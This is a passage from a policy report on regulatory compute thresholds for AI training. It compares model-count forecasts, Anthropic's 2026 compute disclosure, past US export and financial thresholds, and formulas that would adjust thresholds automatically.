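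CNAS also thought frontier models might use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. GPT-4 was probably the first model above 10^25 FLOP, so that would mean runs of more than 10^28. In July 2026 the largest run in Epoch AI's public data was still Grok 4, from a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by then. Either growth has slowed or the largest runs are no longer public.

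### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will cross various thresholds by the end of 2028. They work from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes a model if it is widely cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically important or the best at some task. They fit their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and leave out 2024, because new entries arrive some months late. The forecast has four steps:

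1. **Total compute.** In the database, the compute used to train all models grew 6.3× a year. A separate forecast by a researcher named Dean has AI computation growing 3.4× a year, through more chips (1.35×), better chips (1.65×) and a larger share of chips doing AI work (1.5×). Kumar and Manning give Dean's figure three times as much weight, which produces 4.1×.
2. **The share for training.** They assign 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments and other uses.
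3. **The largest run.** GPT-3 took 46% of the training compute for its year, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning draw this share from a distribution that lies mostly between 5% and 50% and centres on about 16%.
4. **All the smaller runs.** Models in one size range have historically received between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute in total as models a tenth of their size. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, took 90% of the compute.

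The fourth step largely determines the shape of the result. If models a tenth of the size receive about a tenth of the compute, there must be about as many of them. Every tenfold range of sizes then contains roughly the same number of models, and a simplified version of the forecast, derived here rather than taken from the paper, is:

new models above *T* in a year ≈ ln(*M* / *T*) / λ

Here *T* is the threshold, *M* is the size of the year's largest run and λ is that run's share of training compute. In 2023, training Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10^25 operations, or 37% of the total, so the formula gives ln 5 / 0.37, or about four models above 10^25, and the database lists four.

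When *M* grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises by a constant amount, so each year adds a few more new models than the last. The cumulative total therefore grows faster each year, but not exponentially. The table shows this growth in Kumar and Manning's medians, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | All models above 10^25 | All models above 10^26 | That year's models within a factor of ten of the largest |
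|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column gives the count for a frontier-relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could set this threshold every three months at a tenth of the largest run so far, and cover any model at or above it.

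That count is steady almost entirely because of the assumptions. With *T* at a tenth of *M* and λ at its central value of 16%, the formula gives between 14 and 15 models every year. The real number has varied much more, from 7 in 2020 to 19, 16 and then 11 in the following three years. A frontier-relative threshold would still avoid the steady accumulation of models under a fixed line, but a regulator shouldn't plan its staffing around 15 models a year.

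Kumar and Manning tested their method by running it on 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the actual counts, all of which fell inside the 90% intervals. For 2023, the median estimates were 54 models above 10^23 (actual 54), 22 above 10^24 (actual 19) and 4 above 10^25 (actual 4). This test is limited because they used the same years to choose the method's inputs, and some intervals are very wide, such as 36 to 128 for 10^23. The 2024 estimate of 23 models above 10^25, against an actual 24, is a somewhat better test, although they had already set the year's largest run to its known size.

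Their numbers are also not counts of legally covered models. A model released only in China would not come under EU rules, the Act may not cover some image and video generators, and developers might keep some models off the European market. The legal count could also be higher than theirs in places, because companies that modify a model can acquire duties of their own and the database misses models that never became notable. Kumar and Manning expect the database to miss few models near the frontier and more further below it.

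### A second forecast, from investment

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses the same database but starts from spending on the largest training cluster. It converts that spending into operations using chip prices and run length, then uses the historical pattern to estimate how far the year's other models fall below the largest. In the median scenario, 10 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030.

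These figures are higher than Kumar and Manning's, and the gap widens with time. Epoch AI projects 80 models above 10^26 by the end of 2027, compared with Kumar and Manning's 47. Epoch AI's own scenarios for 2030 differ by more than that. It projects 61 models if disappointing progress stops investment from growing and only one or two companies keep up. It projects 528 if investors come to expect widespread automation and many companies train at the frontier. The high scenario would need around 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, which Epoch AI considers possible but unlikely.

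Epoch AI varied each input between its extremes to see how much it changed the number of models above 10^26. In the first years, that number depends heavily on how many developers train close to the record. Later it depends more on the total number of models and how their sizes are distributed. Chip efficiency has little effect because the plausible values for investment in 2030 vary by a factor of about 300, compared with 3 to 10 for chips and the length of training runs.

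The total also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a base model. A law that counted every released version separately would give a higher total for the same training runs.

The EU's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is now far below the frontier, and hundreds of models exceed it. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models above it in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably crossed it. By May 2025 there were at least 324, fewer than half of which were prominent enough to be included in the database used for both forecasts. For a threshold two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the real total is likely to be several times higher than those forecasts.

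### What the counts show in 2026

| | Forecast for end of 2025 | Forecast for end of 2026 | Public count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | About 30 in April 2025; about 18 in May 2026 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 2 in April 2025; 3 in May 2026 |

The forecasts come from Kumar and Manning, who also cite Epoch AI's 2025 counts. CSIS took the 2026 counts from Epoch AI. The total number of models above 10^25 operations can't actually have fallen, because the compute used to train a released model doesn't decrease. The later count may include only models with firmer compute estimates.

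The public count of three models above 10^26 is at the very bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. All three date from the first seven months of that year, and reaching even 12 by the end of 2026 would take nine more in seven months. With Grok 4 as the largest run of 2025, the formula gives only three models if that run took more than half of all the compute that went into the year's released models. Such a large share is hard to believe because Google, OpenAI and others were also training large models, so the public count probably misses several.

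In 2023 the database had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models, and Epoch AI notes that frontier developers have since published fewer details. To find models above 10^25, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. For less well-known developers, it looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to exceed 10^25, such as the original GPT-4. This filter was sensible when few smaller models could match GPT-4. As methods improve, more models pass it with far less compute, so a high score is weak evidence that a model is above the line.

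Neither forecast counts developers, although most legal duties fall on them. The three public models above 10^26 belong to xAI and OpenAI, so those two are the most likely frontier developers under California's SB 53, and Anthropic is probably a third. For the EU's 10^25 line, a rough upper guess is nine developers, which are Epoch AI's seven companies plus Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. This assumes that each has trained at least one such model and offers it in Europe. Because one company can release several large models a year, the number of developers grows more slowly than the number of models. The workload of a regulator that reviews companies therefore rises more slowly than the forecasts suggest.

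### Anthropic's disclosure of 4 December 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies slow down together by agreeing limits on pretraining loss. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan replied on 4 December, giving Anthropic's own loss figures and stating that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, post-training included. In many cases "they used considerably less", according to the passage quoted by backslashN. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and concludes that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of capability.

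Anthropic had made a similar correction before. In early 2025 it told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", according to a passage Willison quoted. At $2 an hour for an H100, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and far below California's. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Some may well have been, but most of those released in 2026 used between one and five times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

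The disclosure matters for every count of large models, because outsiders have to infer compute from indirect evidence, such as the hardware used. An estimate on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that Anthropic trained Mythos, its largest known model, on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s for three months, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The total would be half as large with 16-bit numbers, or a third as large with a third of the chips.

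Another method starts from the prices customers pay. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says he based his earlier guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 models on the size that would give Anthropic a realistic profit on each token. He settled on 650 billion active parameters, with 120 tokens of training data per parameter. After the disclosure, he changed his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens. Both sets of guesses fit the prices, but at six operations per parameter per token, the total falls from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25 operations.

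An error of that size has a larger proportional effect on counts at higher thresholds. If every estimate in the database were four times too high, correcting them would remove ln 4 / 0.16, or about nine, models a year at either threshold in the simplified formula. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2026 would fall from 17 new models to 8 above 10^26, and from 32 to 23 above 10^25. Counts near the frontier are therefore the least reliable, and 10^26 is still near the frontier. Grok 4's estimate would fall to 1.25 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

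There is no evidence that estimates for other companies are wrong by as much. Anthropic may be unusually efficient, as its own staff believe, in which case the estimates for xAI and OpenAI could be about right. The disclosure justifies wider error bars for every model without a published figure, but it doesn't justify dividing every estimate by four.

Anthropic did not say which models stayed under 10^26 or give an exact figure for any of them, and "most" allows for several that went over. Nesov thinks the statement is compatible with totals above 10^26 for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Mythos is the most likely of the three to have gone over, since the hardware estimate would have to be thirteen times too high for it to have stayed under. The statement also covers only released models, but a company can use an unreleased model for its own research, and Anthropic's loss chart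 includes some unreleased models.

It is also unclear which operations Anthropic counted beyond pretraining and post-training. The EU's count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and all earlier training of the same base model. A model just under 10^26 on Anthropic's count could exceed it on a broader one. The difference doesn't matter in Europe if the model is already above 10^25, but the statement doesn't establish whether it is.

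Better methods could also keep later models under the line. In a hypothetical case from Nesov, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three. An equally good model would then take 10^26, right at California's threshold. He still expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10^27, down from his earlier guess of 6 × 10^27. Both forecasts of rapidly rising counts assume that the largest runs keep growing. If they stayed at Grok 4's size, the formula would give about ten new models above 10^26 every year, so the total would keep rising but would no longer accelerate.

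A threshold set relative to the largest training run is also hard to apply if that run's compute is secret. If Grok 4 was the largest run, a threshold at a tenth of its compute is 5 × 10^25, which covers an Opus 4 model at Nesov's revised estimate. If Mythos took 1.3 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 1.3 × 10^26 and exempts most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Coverage would depend on one company's undisclosed figure, so a regulator could not apply the threshold without the power to demand that figure.

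## What happened to fixed thresholds in older laws

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limit on how fast a computer could be before a company needed a licence to export it. Presidents raised the limit seven times between 1994 and 2002, nearly a thousandfold in all, and in 2006 officials replaced the unit of measurement. Dollar thresholds in older laws have eroded far more slowly, but one has not been adjusted since 1972.

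### The limit on computer speed

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because other countries could use them to design weapons, break codes and run military operations. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the method in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), an exporter calculated how quickly each processor could do arithmetic, adjusted the result for the length of the numbers, and combined the figures for all the machine's processors.

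An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government kept fixed thresholds and revised them manually. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces these revisions. From 1996 the limit depended on the destination, and the later rows of the table give the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia.

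| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Supercomputers in general |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers in general |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers |
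| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers |

The 1994 figure was a compromise. Washington wanted 2,000, but Japan, the other main maker of supercomputers, would accept only 1,500.

The 1995 increase drew on *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments. The study found that the government could not effectively control exports of some computers, and it recommended new upper and lower limits that reflected both militarily important uses and what officials could realistically control.

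Goodman and Wolcott, with Patrick Homer, returned to the question in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They tested whether the policy's three premises still held: that some important military problems required such computers, that some countries of concern had the expertise to work on those problems, and that the machines had features that made control possible. As ordinary computers improve, the lowest speed a government can control rises. Once it exceeds the speed required for the military problems, no limit can work.

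### Ordinary computers reach the limit

By about 1999, ordinary computers had nearly caught up with the lower limits. A government review on the website of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, predicted that tens of thousands of 2,000-MTOPS machines, considered "high performance" in 1995, would soon be on sale. American companies planned to sell single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by late 1999 or early 2000.

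In November 1997 Congress made the limits harder to change. It was concerned about proliferation after American computers had turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons site and a Chinese military institute. Under the new rules, exporters had to notify the government before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to the countries of concern. The President could raise that threshold, but only after justifying the change to Congress and waiting six months. The first increase, announced in July 1999, therefore took effect in early 2000, about when single chips were expected to pass the old threshold.

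Because of the delay, the notification limit also stayed at 12,500 until February 2001, although the licence limit had risen to 28,000 in August 2000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.) Manufacturers expected to sell a four-processor computer of about 24,000 MTOPS in autumn 2000. An exporter could ship one to China without a licence but had to give notice first, and would need a licence if another department objected within ten days.

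Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000, but other parts of the 1997 law stayed in force. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the statute required it. A year later officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to need a licence. In 2003 the House rejected repeal by 217 votes to 207.

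### What the auditors found

GAO told Congress in 2000 that the controls were ineffective. Buyers could link uncontrolled machines into a cluster, and clusters of readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. GAO also objected to MTOPS as a unit because it depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory.

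Each time the President raised the limit, the law required a report on all potential military uses of the machines that no longer needed a license. The August 2000 report covered 22 uses, but the 1998 study had identified 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one. The administration expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001, so it set the limit slightly above that. This kept ordinary computers out of the licensing system, but it tied the limit to commercial availability rather than danger.

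The 2002 increase relied on a forecast that proved wrong. The increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report then predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year, and named ten companies. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that by May only one of them, Unisys, was making such a server. Commerce had looked at manufacturers' websites but had not formally studied foreign availability.

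GAO's criticisms are somewhat at odds. In 2000 it argued that buyers could get around the limit with clusters, and in 2002 it faulted the administration for lifting controls on machines that countries of concern had struggled to build. Both criticisms could be right if clusters were easier to build than to operate, as officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had told GAO. Without a vendor's software, they said, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. The limit probably made fast computing less convenient for other countries but did not keep it from them.

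### A new unit in 2006

By 2006 the government had concluded that MTOPS could not separate the specialised machines it was concerned about from ordinary ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave credit for operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly to handle multimedia. This overstated the scientific performance of computers with these processors by up to a factor of two.

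The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and the speed of other processors by 0.3. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, or 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector computer therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion operations a second, and a non-vector computer reached it at 2.5 trillion.

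In 2006, officials stopped counting low-precision operations, which developers now use to train AI models. This shows that a unit suited to one danger can be a poor measure of another.

The new limit was also looser, and Commerce expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90% over the next six months. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials had not documented why they chose 0.75. Of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer have needed a licence. The Defense Department replied that no one could list every military application, as the law required, because computers and their uses changed too quickly.

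Officials missed some thresholds when they updated the rules. One rule required 30 days' notice to Congress before certain sales to military and police users in countries that the US listed as supporting terrorism, but exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS. From 1998 no computer that slow needed a national-security licence, so the exemption covered nothing. It stayed in the regulations until 2006, and the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it. Another limit, for exports under anti-terrorism controls, was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s chip, the Intel 386. The Bureau converted it to the new unit without changing the level.

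### Three thresholds in dollars

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never changed it. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*, $10,000 was then more than a typical household earned in a year. GAO (2024) calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, which means the threshold had fallen to less than a seventh of its original value in real terms. America's Credit Unions (2024) put the equivalent above $75,000 by February 2024, and inflation of 3% a year since then would make it roughly $81,000 today.

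Inflation has brought many ordinary transactions under the reporting requirement. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. GAO also found that law enforcement used only a small portion of the reports during its review, and recommended raising the threshold. Banks and credit unions have pressed for an increase too, but they disagree on the year from which to count inflation. The American Bankers Association (2024) dates the threshold to 80 years ago instead of 1972, which makes its inflation-adjusted value nearly $170,000. A bill listed by BillTrack50 (2025) would raise the threshold to $30,000, about two-fifths of what inflation since 1972 would justify. The bill was in committee in January 2026, and Anthony's (2026) testimony to Congress for the Cato Institute in May still referred to the $10,000 threshold.

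The Treasury set the figure by regulation, so it could presumably have raised it without waiting for Congress, but it did not.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. A fixed threshold covers more banks over time because their assets grow with prices and the economy. Regional banks lobbied for a higher threshold, and in May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve keep some rules for banks above $100 billion. Consumer prices had risen only about 15% since 2010, so adjusting for inflation would have raised the threshold to only about $58 billion. Most of the increase therefore reflected a new judgement about which banks were risky, and indexing the threshold to inflation would not have resolved that dispute.

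Of the examples here, only the merger notification threshold adjusts automatically. Companies must notify the government of large mergers before completing them. Congress left the original $15 million threshold unchanged from 1976 until 2000, when it set a new one of $50 million and tied it to gross national product. The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets it at $133.9 million for 2026. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) gives the previous figure as $126.4 million and notes that the threshold tends to rise every year except in recessions.

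If the threshold had stayed at $50 million, the rule would now cover deals little more than a third as large, relative to the economy, as the smallest it currently covers. The Commission publishes the new threshold each January, so nobody has to lobby for it.

How fast an indexed threshold rises still depends on the index. The same law requires a fee for each notification, based on the size of the deal. The Federal Trade Commission adjusts the size brackets for changes in national product and the fees for changes in consumer prices. Since 2022, the threshold for the top bracket has risen 17%, from $5 billion to $5.869 billion, while the fee for deals in that bracket has risen 9%, from $2.25 million to $2.46 million.

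### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most obvious difference between the older thresholds and AI thresholds is how fast they erode. Between 1972 and 2023, inflation cut the real value of the cash-reporting threshold by a factor of 7.3. The table shows how long a change of the same size takes at other rates, using the central rates from the projection above for AI and the average rise in the limit itself for exports.

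| Threshold and source of drift | Yearly rate | Time for a 7.3-fold change |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reports: consumer prices | 1.04× | 51 years |
| Exports: rise in the MTOPS limit | 2.4× | 2.3 years |
| AI: operations per dollar | 1.4× | 5.9 years |
| AI: compute needed for a given capability | 6× | 1.1 years |

At the central rate, better training methods would thus do in about thirteen months what inflation did to the cash rule in half a century. The export limits are a closer match, and keeping them current took seven revisions in eight years. (The 2.4× rate overstates how quickly individual chips improved, because officials also moved the limit from single processors toward large servers.)

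Each of the older thresholds also drifted for one main reason, either rising prices or faster computers. The rule came to cover more ordinary cases, so the clear remedy was to raise the threshold. Raising the cash threshold to about $80,000, for example, would restore its 1972 value. No single number can do the same for an AI compute threshold, because cheaper computation is a reason to raise it and better training methods are a reason to lower it.

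Exporters, banks and credit unions pressed for higher thresholds because the old ones cost them money. A developer whose capable model has dropped below an AI threshold saves money, so it has little reason to complain. Regulated companies sometimes ask for stricter rules, as Anthropic has in recommending a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. But a legislature that waits for complaints will hear more about small companies the rule covers than about powerful models it misses.

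Banks and AI developers also have different incentives. Hyperdimensional's 2024 post *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that banks generally want to grow, even if growth brings heavier regulation under Dodd-Frank. Computation costs money, so AI developers try to use less of it for the same result even without a legal reason to. The argument is strongest for companies trying to match an existing model more cheaply. Leading developers have mostly used their efficiency gains to do larger training runs, so efficiency has not by itself kept them below the thresholds.

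AI thresholds are better designed than the export limits were in one respect. The MTOPS limit applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could exceed it by linking several machines that were each legal. A training threshold applies to the total operations in a run, regardless of how many chips perform them.

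## Formulas that adjust a threshold automatically

A formula could adjust AI thresholds automatically, as one does for the US merger threshold, but the result depends heavily on what the formula tracks. In a single year, one design would cut a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^25, and another would raise it to 5 × 10^26.

The table shows how each design would adjust its threshold in a year when consumer prices rise 3%, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations, training methods become six times as efficient and the largest training run grows fivefold. The last column gives the rise in capability, measured in effective compute, of a model just under the threshold.

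| Design | Start | After one year | Rise in capability just under the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment, compute line | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 6× |
| No adjustment, cost line | $100 million | $100 million | 8.4× |
| Consumer-price index | $100 million | $103 million | 8.7× |
| Compute-price index | $100 million | $71 million | 6× |
| Scheduled sixfold cut | 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | None |
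| Effective compute | 10^26 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, with typical methods | None |
| A tenth of the largest run | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 30× |
| Best open-weight model | 10^26 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, in the example below | 9× |

Holding capability constant is only one possible aim for a formula. Whatever the aim, regulators need an input they can observe and developers can't manipulate. A company should be able to tell before training whether the rule will cover it, and the formula should still give sensible results if a trend reverses.

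### Consumer prices

SB 1047 contained the simplest formula. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have adjusted the bill's training-cost condition every year from 2026, using California's consumer price index for all urban consumers:

*D*ₜ = *D*₀ × *CPI*ₜ / *CPI*₀

Here *D* is the dollar threshold. With 3% inflation, $100 million becomes $103 million. At October 2026 rental prices, $100 million buys 5.2 × 10^25 operations. A year later, $103 million would buy 7.5 × 10^25, compared with 7.3 × 10^25 for an unadjusted $100 million. The formula therefore slightly speeds up the erosion of a cost threshold. In the central projection, SB 1047's dollar condition would replace its compute threshold as the binding limit about two months earlier.

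The index is public, no AI developer can influence it, and a company knows the adjusted figure before it starts training. But the bill rounded the threshold to the nearest $100, which is too precise given that the choice between two defensible rental prices could change the calculated cost of a training run by more than a factor of two.

The main problem is that consumer prices are almost unrelated to the price of computation. If the price of renting computing power rose 20% in a year of 3% inflation, the adjusted threshold would cover only 4.5 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would tighten without anyone intending it. SB 1047 also applied the index to the $500 million in damage that it used to define a "critical harm". The index suits that figure better, because inflation raises the dollar value of a given amount of damage.

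### The price of computation

A legislature could instead tie the dollar threshold to *P*, the price of one operation:

*D*ₜ = *D*₀ × *P*ₜ / *P*₀

The threshold then buys *D*ₜ / *P*ₜ operations, which equals *D*₀ / *P*₀ in every year, so a cost threshold adjusted this way is a fixed compute threshold. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations after a year, the threshold falls from $100 million to $71 million, and each sum buys 5.2 × 10^25 operations at that year's prices. The legislature could have written that number into the law, and no one would have needed to measure rents.

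The two are equivalent only if the law uses the same price to adjust the threshold and to cost each run. Suppose the law had adjusted the threshold with the SemiAnalysis composite index, while developers costed their runs at one-year contract prices. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell about 1% and contract prices rose 38%. A threshold that started at $100 million would have fallen from the equivalent of 8.4 × 10^25 operations to 6.0 × 10^25. Some large cloud companies also train frontier models, so they could influence an index of posted rental prices, at least slightly.

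Applied to a compute threshold, the index does the opposite:

*T*ₜ = *T*₀ × *P*₀ / *P*ₜ

This formula raises a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to 1.4 × 10^26 after a year, which keeps the cost of reaching it at $192 million. It suits a legislature that wants to keep exempting developers with the same budgets and accepts that the exempt models will become 8.4 times as capable each year, measured by effective compute.

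Indexing the $100 million threshold to the price of a fixed capability would lower it to $11.9 million after a year and keep it at the same level of capability, but this index is the hardest to build.

### A yearly cut written into the law

A legislature that wants to hold capability constant can skip the index and write an assumed rate of algorithmic progress, *g*, into the statute:

*T*ₜ = *T*₀ / *g*^*t*

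With *g* at 6, a threshold of 10^26 falls to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Anyone can calculate the threshold years in advance, and developers cannot influence it. But *g* is a forecast, and plausible values range from 2 to 20. The next table shows the capability attainable just below the threshold after three years, as a multiple of its starting level.

| Cut written into the law | True rate 2× | True rate 6× | True rate 20× |
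|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 216 | 8,000 |
| 2× a year | 1 | 27 | 1,000 |
| 6× a year | 0.04 | 1 | 37 |
| 20× a year | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 |

Halving the threshold every year looks like the safest choice for an ordinary law. It offsets only part of the drift if algorithmic progress is fast, but it is unlikely to cover many models weaker than the legislature intended. Dividing the threshold by six each year works better if progress runs at the central rate, but much worse at the low rate, where after three years the law would cover models with one twenty-seventh of the original capability. If algorithmic progress stopped altogether, any schedule would keep lowering the threshold until someone repealed it.

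Proposals for an international treaty have left changes to the threshold to officials, although a schedule would suit their aim of stopping AI from passing a given level of capability. *Taking control* (2023) recommended an initial ban on training above 10^24 FLOP and proposed an international body, called MAGIC, that would update the figure as techniques improved. A related draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also had a moratorium threshold, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives as 10^21 FLOP. That review lists other proposals with thresholds of 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

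The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose three thresholds:

- Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- Further training of models that predate the agreement is illegal above 10^23.
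- Any run above 10^22 needs approval and monitoring.

The articles that govern these numbers set no timetable for lowering them. A technical body proposes changes, and its director can make a change immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. That change lapses after thirty days unless an executive council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Either could therefore block a permanent cut, even if algorithms were improving quickly.

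Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the 10^24 FLOP threshold to become more capable before any agreement takes effect. Once one does, they would try to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research on better training methods and allowing only approved techniques in runs above 10^22 FLOP. If this worked perfectly, *a* would be 1 and a fixed threshold would hold capability constant. No domestic law with a compute threshold attempts anything similar, and enforcing such restrictions would be much harder than counting chips.

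A steep schedule would also soon conflict with the draft's limits on hardware. The draft allows unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s, reasoning that an illegally large run would take too long on so few chips. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs about 2 × 10^23 operations a year. If the ban's threshold started at 10^24 operations and fell sixfold a year, it would drop below the cluster's annual output within eleven months. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters, or the treaty would ban runs they could not detect.

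Treaty drafters also disagree on the initial threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026) compared eight proposals. Four gave figures, and their thresholds for a ban ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the central rate, that thousandfold difference equals almost four years of algorithmic progress, so the choice of initial threshold matters as much as several years of cuts.

### Effective compute

A law could also measure each developer's efficiency instead of assuming one rate for everyone. It would then cover any model whose effective compute, *C* × *e*, is at least *T*.

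Companies were the first to try thresholds that adjust automatically, in their voluntary safety policies. In 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for them after every twofold rise. Google DeepMind chose sixfold in 2024. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows thirtyfold, and tests would be due about every five months at Anthropic, two and a half months at OpenAI and six months at Google DeepMind.

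Effective compute suits a testing schedule better than a law. A company that underestimates it runs its next test somewhat late, but under a statute with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the same mistake could exempt a model altogether. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. If its methods are six times as efficient as in the base year, the model counts as 1.8 × 10^26 and the rule covers it. If the developer estimates the gain at threefold, the model counts as 9 × 10^25 and is exempt. Both estimates are well within the range that researchers have published, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

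A regulator could reduce this discretion by publishing a reference curve of the loss that base-year methods reach at each level of compute. The developer would measure its model's loss on the same text and read off the equivalent compute. But a curve based on pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it would give OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o nearly equal effective compute despite their very different capabilities. A curve based on benchmark scores would include later training but would give developers a reason to do badly on the benchmarks.

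The reference curve also becomes less reliable with age. After three years at the central rate, testing the curve directly at the performance level of a new model trained with 10^26 operations would take a training run of 2.2 × 10^28 operations using obsolete methods. Nobody would pay for that, so the regulator would have to extrapolate from much smaller runs. Gains that depend on scale make that extrapolation risky.

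The formula responds well if progress slows or reverses, because *e* stops rising and the threshold stops tightening. A company can also use smaller runs to forecast its model's loss before training, although it can't be sure how much any later training will add.

### Lines that follow the largest runs

Frontier-relative thresholds move up with the leaders:

*T*ₜ = *f* × *M*ₜ

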